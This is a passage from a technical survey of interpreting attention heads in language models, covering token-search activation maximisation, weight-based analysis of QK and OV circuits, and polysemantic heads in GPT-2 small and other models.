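where $w_k$ is the part of the latent's encoder direction that reads from head $k$. A search could maximise the term for one head and ignore the rest, so no other head in the layer could raise the target. One latent in a two-layer model responds to a token that "board" followed earlier in the text, such as the second "black" in "blackboard: shared black". Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of similar induction latents, so targets of this kind include behaviours that depend on matching tokens.

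### What the softmax does to a token search

Saturation is less of a problem for token search than for gradient ascent on continuous vectors. The gradient of the attention weight equals the gradient of its log-odds multiplied by $a_{ij}(1-a_{ij})$. This factor is the same for every swap, so it shrinks all the estimated effects proportionally and leaves their order unchanged. GCG uses only the order to shortlist swaps and pick the best one, so apart from rounding errors, it would run identically on the weight and on the log-odds.

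A fluency penalty removes this protection. Suppose the chosen key has an attention weight of 0.001 and a swap raises its log-odds by 1. The attention weight rises by only 0.0017, so at EPO's lowest penalty weight, 0.1, an increase of 0.017 in cross-entropy would cancel the gain. If the target were the log-odds, cross-entropy would have to increase by 10 to cancel it. Thompson and colleagues say that their settings suit targets on the same scale as the cross-entropy and that other targets need rescaling. Attention weights can't exceed 1, so they need rescaling.

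The search should also exclude the first position as a key, because it is often an attention sink. Prompt length matters too, since a 12-token prompt can't activate a head that attends only to tokens more than 12 positions back.

### Matching one token

An induction head is harder to activate because the same token has to appear at two positions in the prompt. Suppose the target is the attention weight from the last token of a 12-token prompt to the token after an earlier copy of it, or zero if there is no earlier copy. Random prompts almost never contain an earlier copy, so the search starts at zero.

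The last token can usefully match any of the tokens at positions 1 to 10. A match with position 11 doesn't help, because the token after it is the last token itself. For each of the ten positions, the search can change either token to match the other, so 20 of the 603,072 possible swaps are useful.

An EPO run tests 76,800 children. If the gradient says nothing about which swaps are useful, the expected number of hits is

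$$76{,}800 \times \frac{20}{603{,}072} \approx 2.5.$$

This assumes that the prompts contain no repeats until the first hit, and that every swap is equally likely to reach the shortlist. With an average of 2.5 hits, the chance of at least one would be 92% if all the draws were independent. But the shortlist of 512 tokens per position stays the same until the prompt changes. If the prompt never changed, the chance that the shortlist contained any of the 20 swaps would be only 19%, although a swap that did make the list would be drawn about a dozen times. In a real run, the chance of at least one hit would be somewhere between 19% and 92%.

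The estimate is sensitive to several choices:

- With Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, the expected number of hits falls to 0.5.
- If the match may end at any position instead of only the last, there are 110 useful swaps, and the expected number rises to 14.
- If the gradient placed all 20 useful swaps on the shortlist, the expected number would be 250, and the first hit would usually come within two steps.

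The gradient may well be informative if the researcher fixes the key position. In the simplified formula for an induction head, the raw score between two fixed positions is a linear function of the last token's embedding, so the gradient estimate is exact. If the head strongly favours copies, the correct token will rank near the top. Only two swaps are useful for a fixed key, so an uninformative gradient would give 0.25 expected hits, but a good ranking would more than make up for having so few useful swaps. Normalisation and the other components of a real model make the estimate less accurate.

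Drawing replacements from a language model's predictions, as ADAPT does for half of its swaps, would also help. A token with a predicted probability of 1% is about 500 times as likely to be drawn this way as it would be at random from GPT-2's vocabulary. Since language models often predict repeats, this should produce matches sooner. A more direct solution is to add a move that copies a token from one position to another. A 12-token prompt allows 132 such copies, of which 20, or about one in seven, are useful.

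The search can find a match and then lose it, because each time EPO restarts, it keeps only the prompt that scores best at a randomly drawn penalty weight. Suppose a match raises the attention weight by 0.7. At the highest penalty weight EPO can draw, 6, a competing prompt would replace it if its cross-entropy were lower by more than 0.12. Rescaling the target would make EPO less likely to discard the match.

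### Matching two tokens

Some heads respond strongly only when more than one token matches. Kissane and colleagues tested two induction heads in GPT-2 small, 5.1 and 5.5, on random sequences, varying how many tokens before the key were repeated. With one repeated token, head 5.5 had an induction score of about 0.7, while head 5.1 scored below 0.3. With two or more, head 5.1 scored above 0.7.

They then took real passages in which at least two tokens matched and replaced one of the earlier tokens with a random one, leaving a single match. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

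For a search on head 5.1, the first correct swap may therefore bring almost no reward. The synthetic test allows for a small reward, but the edited passages suggest hardly any. If the reward is too small, a slightly more fluent child will displace the half-finished match. Even if the search kept that match, at most two of the 603,072 swaps would complete the pair, so an entire run with an uninformative gradient would average 0.25 hits.

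Changing two tokens at once doesn't solve the problem by itself, because only 36 of about 167 billion pairs of swaps are useful. The last two tokens could have an earlier copy in nine places, and each match can be created in four ways.

| Behaviour | Useful changes to a 12-token prompt without repeats | Expected hits in 76,800 random tries |
|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | None needed | Every prompt works |
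| Attend to an earlier copy of the last token | 22 swaps (20 if the first position is excluded as a key) | 2.8 (2.5) |
| Attend to the token after an earlier copy | 20 swaps | 2.5 |
| The same, with one fixed key position | 2 swaps | 0.25 |
| Attend to the token after an earlier copy of the last two tokens | 36 pairs of swaps | 0.00002 |

Words made of two tokens cause the same problem, and Thompson and colleagues suggest letting the search insert and delete tokens. For head 5.1, copying two neighbouring tokens together would be more effective, because 18 of the 110 ways to copy one pair over another produce the match.

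The previous-token head in the first row has the opposite problem because a random prompt already gives it a high attention weight, so the search has nothing to find. The researcher would have to notice that prompts from different runs share no tokens and that only position matters.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The experiment should begin with heads whose behaviour is already known, because if a search can't recover that behaviour, its results on other heads mean little. GPT-2 small has suitable heads of every kind in the table. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* also lists three heads that it doesn't characterise, and running the search on those could show whether it discovers anything new.

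| Heads in GPT-2 small | Known behaviour | What successful prompts should show |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 and 4.11 | Previous-token | No shared tokens, and a high weight from the start |
| 0.1 and 3.0 | Duplicate-token | The last token also appears earlier |
| 5.5 | Induction after one matching token | The last token appears earlier, followed by the key |
| 5.1 | Induction after two matching tokens | The last two tokens appear earlier, followed by the key |
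| 9.4, 6.2 and 0.11 | Uncharacterised | Unknown |

The test should also include some randomly chosen heads, since heads with known behaviours are probably easier targets than average. It should also include heads from a copy of the model with random weights, because some methods give plausible explanations even for untrained networks, as Cardoso and colleagues point out.

Each head needs several targets, such as the log-odds for a fixed pair, the length of the output and one head's contribution to a latent. It also needs many starting prompts, because EPO's results varied so much on the "example" neuron. Twenty heads, with four targets per head and ten starts per target, make 800 runs. At the 80 seconds per run that Cardoso and colleagues report for the larger Gemma 2 2B, these would take about 18 hours.

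The main baseline is the set of corpus passages that most activate the same target. Cardoso and colleagues divide a prompt's activation by the highest in the corpus, but this ratio is not very informative for attention weights, because the best passages may already reach 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. The difference in log-odds would be more informative. Comparing the search with one that swaps tokens at random, instead of ranking swaps by gradient, would test whether the gradient helps.

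A high activation doesn't show that the optimised prompts explain what the head does. To test whether they do, one group of people or language models could read the prompts, describe the head, and predict its attention on new text. Another group would do the same with corpus passages. Neither group must know the head's established label. Luger and colleagues already invite readers of the Transformer Circuits Thread to guess where tokens attend and then check.

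Several studies have automated parts of this test. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, GPT-4 described when a head was active and then classified new prompts as active or inactive. The score averaged GPT-4's accuracy on the two groups, so always answering "active" would get 0.5, but it would get a perfect score if a test set contained only active prompts. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) avoids this problem for its attention features by testing each GPT-4o explanation on four top passages and four random ones.

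Predicting the whole attention pattern is more demanding. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write a Python program for each head that takes only the text and predicts the attention weights. They compared the predicted weights $\hat a_{ij}$ with the real ones on held-out stories using

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(a_{ij}, \hat a_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(a_{ij}, \hat a_{ij})},$$

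which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 if the two never overlap. The best program for each head in GPT-2 small scored 0.69 on average.

Attention sinks can inflate this measure. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token, a program that predicts 1 there and 0 elsewhere scores 0.82 (0.9/1.1) without capturing anything else the head does. First-token programs were the best fit for a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads. A test of optimised prompts should therefore leave out the first position and rescale the remaining weights.

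Hayes and colleagues also found that for 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one the language model had written for a different head. A description can evidently predict a head's attention without being specific to that head. The experiment should also test each description on other heads, to see whether it predicts its own head's attention better than theirs.

Finally, a prompt written by hand can show why a search failed. For head 5.1, the researcher could write a 12-token prompt that repeats two tokens and measure the target on it. If this prompt scores higher than anything the search found, the search did not find the maximum. If the search found a higher-scoring prompt with no repeated tokens, either the target rewards something other than induction or the head has another behaviour.

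## Can a head's preferred inputs be calculated from its weights?

For a head in the first layer, researchers can use the model's weights to score every possible pair of tokens without running the model on any text. The head's only inputs are token embeddings and position information, so the content-dependent part of its attention score involves just two tokens. Heads in later layers also receive the output of earlier layers, so the same calculation explains less of what they do.

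### Scoring every pair of tokens

Leave out normalisation and position for the moment, and let $w_u$ and $w_v$ be the embeddings of two tokens. If $u$ is at the query position and $v$ at the key position, their attention score is

$$T_{uv} = \frac{w_u W_{QK}\, w_v^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

This score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each embedding when the other is held fixed. Stacking all the embeddings into the table $W_E$ gives the matrix of all scores, $T = W_E W_{QK} W_E^\top / \sqrt{d_k}$. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Elhage and colleagues used this product without the scaling factor to interpret heads directly from their weights.

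Each row of $T$ contains one query token's scores with every possible key, so the largest entry in the row shows which key that query matches best. Finding this entry needs no starting prompt and can't stop at a local maximum. Because the right answer is known for first-layer heads, they would be a useful test for token search.

GPT-2's vocabulary gives $50{,}257^2$ token pairs, or about 2.5 billion, for each head. With queries and keys of 64 numbers, scoring them takes about 160 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in about a second. Storing every score would take around 10 gigabytes per head, so keeping only the highest scores in each row is more practical.

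In a small example, the vocabulary is "ice", "clotted" and "cream". Each word's embedding has three numbers, which stand for "comes before a food", "food" and "rare word". The embeddings are $(1,0,0)$ for "ice", $(0.6,0,0.8)$ for "clotted" and $(0,1,0)$ for "cream". Queries and keys are single numbers, with $W_Q = (0,4,0)^\top$ and $W_K = (1,0,0)^\top$. The three queries are then 0, 0 and 4, and the three keys are 1, 0.6 and 0. Multiplying each query by each key gives the whole table.

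| Query token | Score with "ice" | Score with "clotted" | Score with "cream" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ice" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "clotted" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "cream" | 4 | 2.4 | 0 |

"Cream" matches "ice" best and "clotted" second best, while the other two tokens have no preference.

Scores are comparable only within a row, because a constant added to all of a query's scores cancels in the softmax. The largest entry in the table therefore may not be the head's strongest preference. Elhage and colleagues say there is no clearly right way to put different queries on one scale.

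A second table, $W_E W_{OV} W_U$, shows how attending to each token affects the logit of every other token, where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. Elhage and colleagues read the two tables together in one-layer models without feed-forward layers. For example, "K" attends back to "Israel" and the head promotes "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

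The tables also revealed mistakes that heads make. A head that attends from both "in" and "at" to an earlier "keep" can promote "mind" and "bay", which helps with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But what the head promotes depends only on the attended token, so it must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Real text seldom contains these phrases, so a corpus search would probably miss these mistakes.

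### Adding normalisation and position

GPT-2 normalises a vector by subtracting its average, dividing by its standard deviation, and applying a fixed scale and offset. A researcher can build every step except the division into the head's matrices in advance. The division changes which tokens match best. If the embedding of "clotted" had been twice as long, $(1.2,0,1.6)$, its score with "cream" without normalisation would have been 4.8, higher than the 4 for "ice".

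*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) found that rarer tokens in GPT-2 small tend to have embeddings with larger variance (a rank correlation of −0.63 between frequency and variance). A table that ignored normalisation would therefore tend to exaggerate the scores of rare tokens.

GPT-2 also adds a vector $p_i$ for each position $i$ to the token embedding $t_i$. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of $t_i + p_i$, the full first-layer score is

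$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \left[ \frac{(t_i + p_i)\, W_{QK}\, (t_j + p_j)^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\, (t_j + p_j)^\top}{\sigma_j} \right],$$

where $b$ is a fixed vector that comes from a constant GPT-2 adds to every query. Multiplying out gives six terms. One compares the two tokens, as in the table above. Another compares the two positions, and two more compare a token with a position. The last two depend only on the key, so they raise or lower its score whatever the query is.

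To study the first term, Kamoda and colleagues fixed a query token and scored all 50,257 possible keys. For "iens", the two best keys in head 0.7 were " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the top three were " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". Head 0.1 instead gave the highest scores to keys identical to the query, so it can be identified as a duplicate-token head from its weights alone. The test on repeated random tokens gave the same result.

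High-scoring keys were then checked against web text to see whether they come before the query token. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, head 0.7 scored 0.88 and head 0.1 scored 0.40. Head 0.7 therefore seems to join the pieces of words and names.

The position terms favour nearby tokens in both heads. On real text, these terms alone predicted attention fairly well in head 0.7 but not in head 0.1, where the match between identical tokens outweighs position. Head 0.7 also favours rare keys regardless of the query (a rank correlation of −0.68 with frequency), so the table of token pairs doesn't fully determine even its content preferences.

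Normalisation may also help create the attention sink. The first position's vector has an exceptionally large variance, so normalising it moves a negative score close to zero. The first token then scores higher than keys whose scores remain well below zero.

Models such as Llama 3 rotate queries and keys according to their positions instead of adding position vectors. The score of a token pair then depends on the distance between the tokens, so each distance needs its own table.

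### Why the calculation weakens in later layers

In the last layer of GPT-2 small, the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of 143 earlier components (12 heads and a feed-forward block in each of 11 layers). A head's attention score has one term for each pairing of these 144 vectors at the query position with the 144 at the key position, or 20,736 terms in total. Only one term compares the embeddings directly. The weights alone don't determine the others, because an earlier head's output depends on where it attended and a feed-forward block's output is a nonlinear function of its input.

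A table is still useful if one earlier head is responsible for most of the match. For an induction head that reads from a previous-token head, the relevant table is

$$W_E\, W_{QK} \left(W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\right)^\top W_E^\top,$$

again without the scaling. It compares the current token with the token just before the key. Its diagonal gives each token's score with itself, and the diagonal adds up to the sum of the table's eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues found that these eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive for the induction heads of a two-layer model, which is what matching identical tokens requires. They caution that positive eigenvalues show a match only on average, since individual tokens can still have negative scores with themselves.

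Researchers can find connections between heads by measuring how strongly one head's output matrix overlaps with what a later head reads. Without running the model, *Talking Heads* (2024) used a refined version of this measure to recover the connections between the GPT-2 heads that complete the "Mary and John" sentences. It also found new connections to one of these heads, but researchers had to run text through the model and do causal experiments to begin working out what those connections do.

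Another approach replaces tokens with learned features. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) splits attention scores into contributions from pairs of features in a model of the board game Othello, much as QK attribution does on single passages. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits the weights themselves into components. On a "Mary and John" sentence, some of the strongest pairs in the previous-token head 4.11 include components active at almost every token. Another strong pair matches a query component for "follows a name" with a key component for names, so the head's attention to the previous token depends partly on content.

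### The best possible directions

There is also an exact answer for any layer if the inputs may be arbitrary vectors. Singular value decomposition splits a head's QK matrix into pairs of directions:

$$x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^\top = \sum_k \mu_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)(x_j \cdot v_k).$$

The directions $u_k$ are at right angles to one another, as are the $v_k$, and the singular values $\mu_k$ are ordered from largest to smallest. Among all pairs of vectors of length 1, the query-side vector $u_1$ and the key-side vector $v_1$ give the highest score. They are the counterpart of the best input to a first-layer image unit, which is a picture of the unit's own weights. However, there may be no text that produces these vectors, and they may have no meaning.

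Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, investigated when a head's singular vectors align with features. They trained a toy model with 20 features, each a direction in a 10-dimensional space, and a head that had to attend whenever one feature was in the query and another was in the key. After training, the singular vector $u_1$ pointed along the first feature and $v_1$ along the second. They proved that this alignment is exact when features are spread evenly in all directions. When the spread was as uneven as they estimated for GPT-2, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75.

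The evidence from real language models is indirect, because nobody knows their true features. If singular vectors align with features, only a few pairs $(u_k, v_k)$ should account for a head's preference for one key over the others. On a "Mary and John" sentence, one to four of the 64 pairs typically accounted for this preference in Pythia-160M's relevant heads. When Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the directions but kept the singular values the same, the preference no longer depended on so few pairs.

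The largest contributions often came from pairs with some of the smallest singular values. The vectors $u_1$ and $v_1$ maximise the score in theory, but these heads mostly used other directions on this task. The calculated maximum can therefore be a poor description of what a head does.

### Calculating what a head writes

The OV circuit instead determines which tokens the head would respond to most strongly if it attended to them. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, calculated this for six models with up to 70 billion parameters, using each head's table of effects on the logits, $W_E W_{OV} W_U$.

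They collected pairs of tokens for 20 relations, such as a country and its capital. A head's score for a relation was the share of pairs in which the second token was among the top entries in the first token's row. In most models they used the top 10 entries, or only the top one for copying. They counted a head as implementing the relation if its score reached 15%.

These scores come from raw embeddings, so they could have been misleading in later layers. To check, Elhelo and Geva ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded which tokens each head promoted. When each head in Llama-3.1 8B could attend only to the subject ("England" in this example), the calculated and observed scores correlated at 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations. Some correlations were weaker, such as 0.46 for companies and their products. With normal attention, the correlation for a word's last letter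 fell from 0.67 to 0.36.

They also removed up to 150 of the heads with the highest scores for a relation and measured accuracy on questions that require that relation. The table gives some of the results for Pythia 12B.

| Relation | Accuracy, whole model | Without these heads | Without random heads | Control tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
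| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |

The heads for capitals mattered almost exclusively to their own relation, but removing those for comparatives also damaged other tasks considerably.

To look for behaviours that nobody had listed in advance, Elhelo and Geva ranked the vocabulary by

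$$\frac{\lVert w_v W_{OV} \rVert}{\lVert w_v \rVert}.$$

The ranking uses the length of the projected value, adjusted for the length of the embedding, so it is a form of activation maximisation over single tokens. GPT-4o received the top 30 tokens for each head, along with the five tokens that the head promotes most in response to each. It found a pattern in 62% of 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One head mapped periods of time to longer ones, such as "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". A human check found that GPT-4o was right in 80% of cases about whether a pattern existed.

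GPT-4o found patterns in 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but in only 20% to 60% of those in the early and last layers. The table of attention scores, by contrast, is most complete in the first layer. For many later heads, we can therefore calculate more reliably what they would copy than where they attend.

### From outputs back to inputs

If a part of a network promotes tokens similar to those that activate it, its outputs can suggest inputs to try. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) tested this on neurons and SAE latents, but not on attention heads. One of its methods finds the tokens a latent promotes by multiplying the latent's direction by $W_U$, a single matrix multiplication. The other amplifies the latent on a few prompts and records which logits change most.

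Descriptions based on max-activating passages usually predicted a latent's inputs better, while the output-based descriptions predicted its effects better. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 latents of Gemma 2 2B. They judged 41% of the pairs similar and 13% unrelated. In the rest, either the two descriptions covered complementary aspects of the latent or the output-based one was more general.

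Output-based descriptions can also help when a corpus contains no activating passage. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 latents that appeared to be dead because they had not activated on any passage in a public database. For each latent, they generated 150 sentences from its output-based descriptions and built 1,450 sequences from its top and bottom output tokens. Of the latents from the residual stream, 62% activated on at least one of these prompts, compared with only 9.1% of those from feed-forward layers.

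For 73% of the revived latents, a start token followed by one other token was enough to activate them. Sentences written by a language model worked for only 12%. These prompts show that the latents can activate, but a two-token prompt is little evidence of when they would do so in ordinary text. With 1,600 prompts per latent, some successes may also be due more to the number of attempts than to the descriptions.

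This approach should work well for a copying head, which promotes the same tokens it attends to. It would be less direct for a head that attends to a word and promotes its translation.

### Turning both circuits into rules

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) analysed where a head attends together with what it writes. They trained a separate autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and tried to predict when each autoencoder's latents would be active. For the heads' inputs, they used an existing autoencoder with 24,576 latents, which gives about 604 million possible pairs of query and key latents.

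For each output latent, they took the 100 key latents that promote it most through the OV circuit, then the 100 query latents that best match each key latent through the QK circuit. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by multiplying the two weight-based scores or by using gradients from a small set of passages. Each pair gives a rule, such as "If" followed somewhere later by "then" for one first-layer latent.

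About 100 rules were enough to describe most output latents well, although they were less accurate in higher layers. Ranking by gradients found more of the active cases with fewer rules, but produced more false alarms. The test compared the passages that activated a latent most strongly with random passages on which it was inactive, so it seldom included text that resembled a match but did not activate the latent.

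Other rules describe what suppresses a latent. One first-layer latent activates when "://" comes before "com", as in a web address. But "com" matches "twitter" more strongly than it matches "://" (0.097 against 0.079), and "twitter" does not promote the latent. If "twitter" is in the text, it takes attention away from "://" and the latent's activation falls. Friedman and colleagues found possible distractors like this for more than a quarter of first-layer latents and a larger share in higher layers. As predicted, adding distractor words to the start of passages lowered the latents' activations.

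This rule would not show up in the top passages, and neither would the exception to the line-width head's rule about years. In this respect, the weights are more informative than a corpus search.

### What the weights leave out

A table of scores lists every pair in the same way, whether the pair is common or never occurs. Kamoda and colleagues needed counts from real text to establish that head 0.7 favours tokens that belong together. Friedman and colleagues likewise found more of the active cases when they used passages to choose among their rules. Some weights may also have hardly been trained. GPT-2's vector for the last of its 1,024 positions behaves unlike those just before it, probably because the model never had to predict a token after that position. A high score calculated from such a vector may not reflect anything the model has learned.

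The weights also don't determine how much attention a matching pair will get, because that depends on the other keys in the text. In the toy example, the score of "cream" with "clotted" is always 2.4. In the text "clotted cream", this gives "clotted" 0.92 of the attention from "cream", but if "ice" comes earlier in the text, its score of 4 reduces that share to 0.17. Many weak matches can also outweigh a strong one. Five copies of "clotted" would together get slightly more attention than one "ice". Someone who finds a promising pair in the table still has to run the head on passages that contain it.

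## Can one maximising input represent a head with several behaviours?

A single maximising input shows at most the behaviour that raises the target furthest, which may not be the head's most frequent behaviour. Suppose a head writes an output of length 6 when it joins the pieces of long words and one of length 8 when it completes web addresses. If the target is output length, the maximising prompt will contain a web address, even if the head joins word pieces a hundred times as often. If the target is the attention weight, both behaviours can bring it close to 1, so the search returns whichever it reaches first.

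### Heads with one main behaviour

The best evidence for a head with a single role comes from head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that this head stops the model from repeating words too readily. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends from "and" to the first "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

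The weights support this description. For 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token's logit among the ten that fall most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, a query containing only the prediction of a token best matches that same token's key.

To measure how much of the head's effect this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else. At each query position, they kept the contributions of only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each contribution, they kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They then calculated

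$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}},$$

where $D_{\text{kept}}$ is how far the model's predictions moved when only copy suppression remained, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ is how far they moved when an average replaced the head's whole direct effect. (Both use the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The result on web text was 76.9%. Restricting only which tokens contribute gave 95.2%, and restricting only what they write gave 81.1%, so most of what the description misses is in the head's output.

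The remaining 23% isn't necessarily a separate behaviour, since the test also discards any copy suppression that works in a slightly different way. In the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most, the description explained 88.1% of the effect. Extreme cases are therefore fairly representative of this head. Its maximising prompts could still be hard to interpret, because the model predicts a repeat in all of them, but that prediction doesn't appear in the text.

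Head 10.7 also shows how one behaviour can look like several. Earlier studies had described heads that favour the wrong name in the "Mary and John" sentences, and heads that oppose induction on repeated random tokens. Head 10.7 scored higher than any other head in GPT-2 small on measures of both effects, and copy suppression accounts for both effects.

Successor heads have an equally clear main behaviour, but it accounts for less of what they do. These heads promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". Gould, Ong and colleagues (*Successor Heads*, 2023) found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They studied head 12.0 of Pythia-1.4B on 128 512-token passages from the Pile. They replaced the head's direct effect with its average and recorded where the model's predictions got worse.

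Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's total benefit to the predictions, and 28.7% fitted none of the categories that Gould and colleagues had defined. The remaining third came from copying earlier tokens, promoting a later item that isn't the immediate successor (such as "third" after "first"), and completing acronyms. For example, after "Microsoft Test Manager (", the head promotes "MT". Gould and colleagues therefore call the head "interpretably polysemantic". The shares are approximate because their rules counted a case as succession if any of the five most attended tokens came just before the correct answer in a sequence.

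Succession seems to be one behaviour rather than a separate one for each sequence. Gould and colleagues trained a linear classifier on numbers to predict a token's place in its sequence, modulo 10. The classifier was also right for 94 of 102 tokens from other sequences, such as months and letters, so the model seems to represent order in a shared way across sequences. A maximising prompt that contained only "Monday" would not reveal this shared representation.

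### Heads with several unrelated behaviours

Head 1.4 of a small transformer with four attention layers and no feed-forward layers has at least three important behaviours. Researchers ran the model on 5,000 prompts of web text and code and classified the head's attention at about 5 million query positions. They labelled a position with a behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the attention there. The head most often attended to the few most recent tokens. The next most common categories were inactivity, where the head attended to the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, and patterns that fitted no label.

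The researchers then wrote prompts for three behaviours. At the position where each behaviour should occur, they made the head attend only to the start token and checked whether the model still predicted the obvious next token.

| Behaviour of head 1.4 | Prompts | Correct, head intact | Correct, head ablated | Mean probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28, 0.09 |
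| Attending from an indented line break to a more deeply indented one | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55, 0.11 |
| Attending to the last few tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87, 0.40 |

Ablating the head at other positions in the same prompts had little effect, so each behaviour matters at a specific point. The table doesn't show how often the behaviours occur in ordinary text, because the researchers wrote the prompts to produce them. A search that maximised this head's attention weight would probably miss two of the three behaviours. Almost any prompt lets the head attend to a recent token, so the search could reach a high weight without repetition or indentation.

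To find out how common such heads are, Kissane and colleagues surveyed all 144 heads of GPT-2 small using the latents of their attention-output autoencoders. The direction that a latent writes has one slice for each head in the layer. If $d_{m,k}$ is the slice of latent $m$ that belongs to head $k$, the head's share of the latent is

$$r_{m,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{m,k} \rVert}{\sum_{k'} \lVert d_{m,k'} \rVert}.$$

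For each head, one of the researchers examined the ten latents with the highest shares. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic.

The figure depends on how finely we divide behaviours. Eight more heads had only one or two latents that did not fit a single behaviour. Head 5.10 counted as polysemantic because its ten latents tracked unrelated topics, although tracking the topic of a text could be a single behaviour. On the other hand, ten latents may be too few to reveal a head's less prominent roles. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't prove a head has only one role.

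The top latents for head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed by "Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. An ablation test that didn't use latents confirmed this. On prompts written for each task, ablating head 10.2 harmed the predictions more than ablating any other head in its layer. A maximising prompt for this head could easily show only one of these tasks.

### Polysemanticity with and without superposition

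In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. Luger and colleagues argue that a polysemantic neuron always involves superposition, but that a polysemantic head need not.

Unlike a head, a neuron can only write along one fixed direction, scaled by its activation. If it responds equally strongly to cats and cars, it writes the same vector for both, and later components need other neurons to tell which was present. A head can write in as many independent directions as its value vectors have dimensions, typically 64 or 128. For example, it could write $(3, 0)$ when it joins the pieces of a word and $(0, 3)$ when it finds a previous line break. A later component that reads only the first coordinate would respond only to the first behaviour.

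A search can use the same separation. Maximising $h_i \cdot u$ finds the word when $u = (1, 0)$ and the line break when $u = (0, 1)$. The researcher has to know which directions to try, but can get candidates from the head's outputs on a corpus. Luger and colleagues have not established whether their example, the line-width head, is free of superposition.

If a behaviour is instead spread over several heads, which researchers call attention superposition, no single head is the right target. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes one situation that could produce it. The query token stays fixed, but what the model should copy from one token also depends on other tokens, which favours combining several heads.

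*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports experiments on transformers trained to predict several independent processes at once, so the correct computation was known exactly. The task determined only the heads' combined contribution. Some heads specialised in one process, others contributed jointly to one, and others contributed to several. A single head could look uninterpretable even when the heads together carried out the computation precisely.

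The evidence from real language models is less direct. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained units that could each use any combination of the heads in a layer. When they restricted every unit to one head, the model usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same accuracy, and the units were harder to interpret. They called this a moderate update towards attention superposition, though part of the difference may come from giving the units less freedom. A year later, Luger and colleagues wrote that they still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model.

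They would particularly like to find a behaviour hidden in the weak activations of many heads, each of which looks interpretable when strongly active. Activation maximisation would be the wrong way to look for it, because the input that maximises each head would show some other behaviour.

### Looking for several maxima

The simplest remedy is to run the search many times, but this can easily miss behaviours that few starting prompts lead to. If one run in 20 ends at a second behaviour, 60 runs have a 5% chance of never finding it. If only one run in 100 does, that chance is 55%. ADAPT's separate groups of prompts preserve some variety within a run, but their purpose is to find a higher maximum.

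Diverse optimisation makes variety part of the target. Olah and colleagues did this for images by optimising several at once and penalising similarity between them. For a set of prompts $t_1, \dots, t_K$, the corresponding objective is

$$\sum_k f(t_k) - \mu \sum_{k<l} \text{sim}(t_k, t_l),$$

where $f$ is the original target, "sim" measures how similar two prompts are, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two web-address prompts score 8.0 and 7.9 and have a similarity of 0.9, while a prompt with a long word scores 6.0 and has a similarity of 0.1 with each of them. Keeping both web addresses gives $15.9 - 0.9\mu$, and keeping the better one with the long word gives $14.0 - 0.1\mu$. The long word therefore appears only if $\mu$ is above about 2.4. Too strong a penalty has its own cost, since Olah and colleagues found that the pressure to be different could introduce irrelevant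 details.

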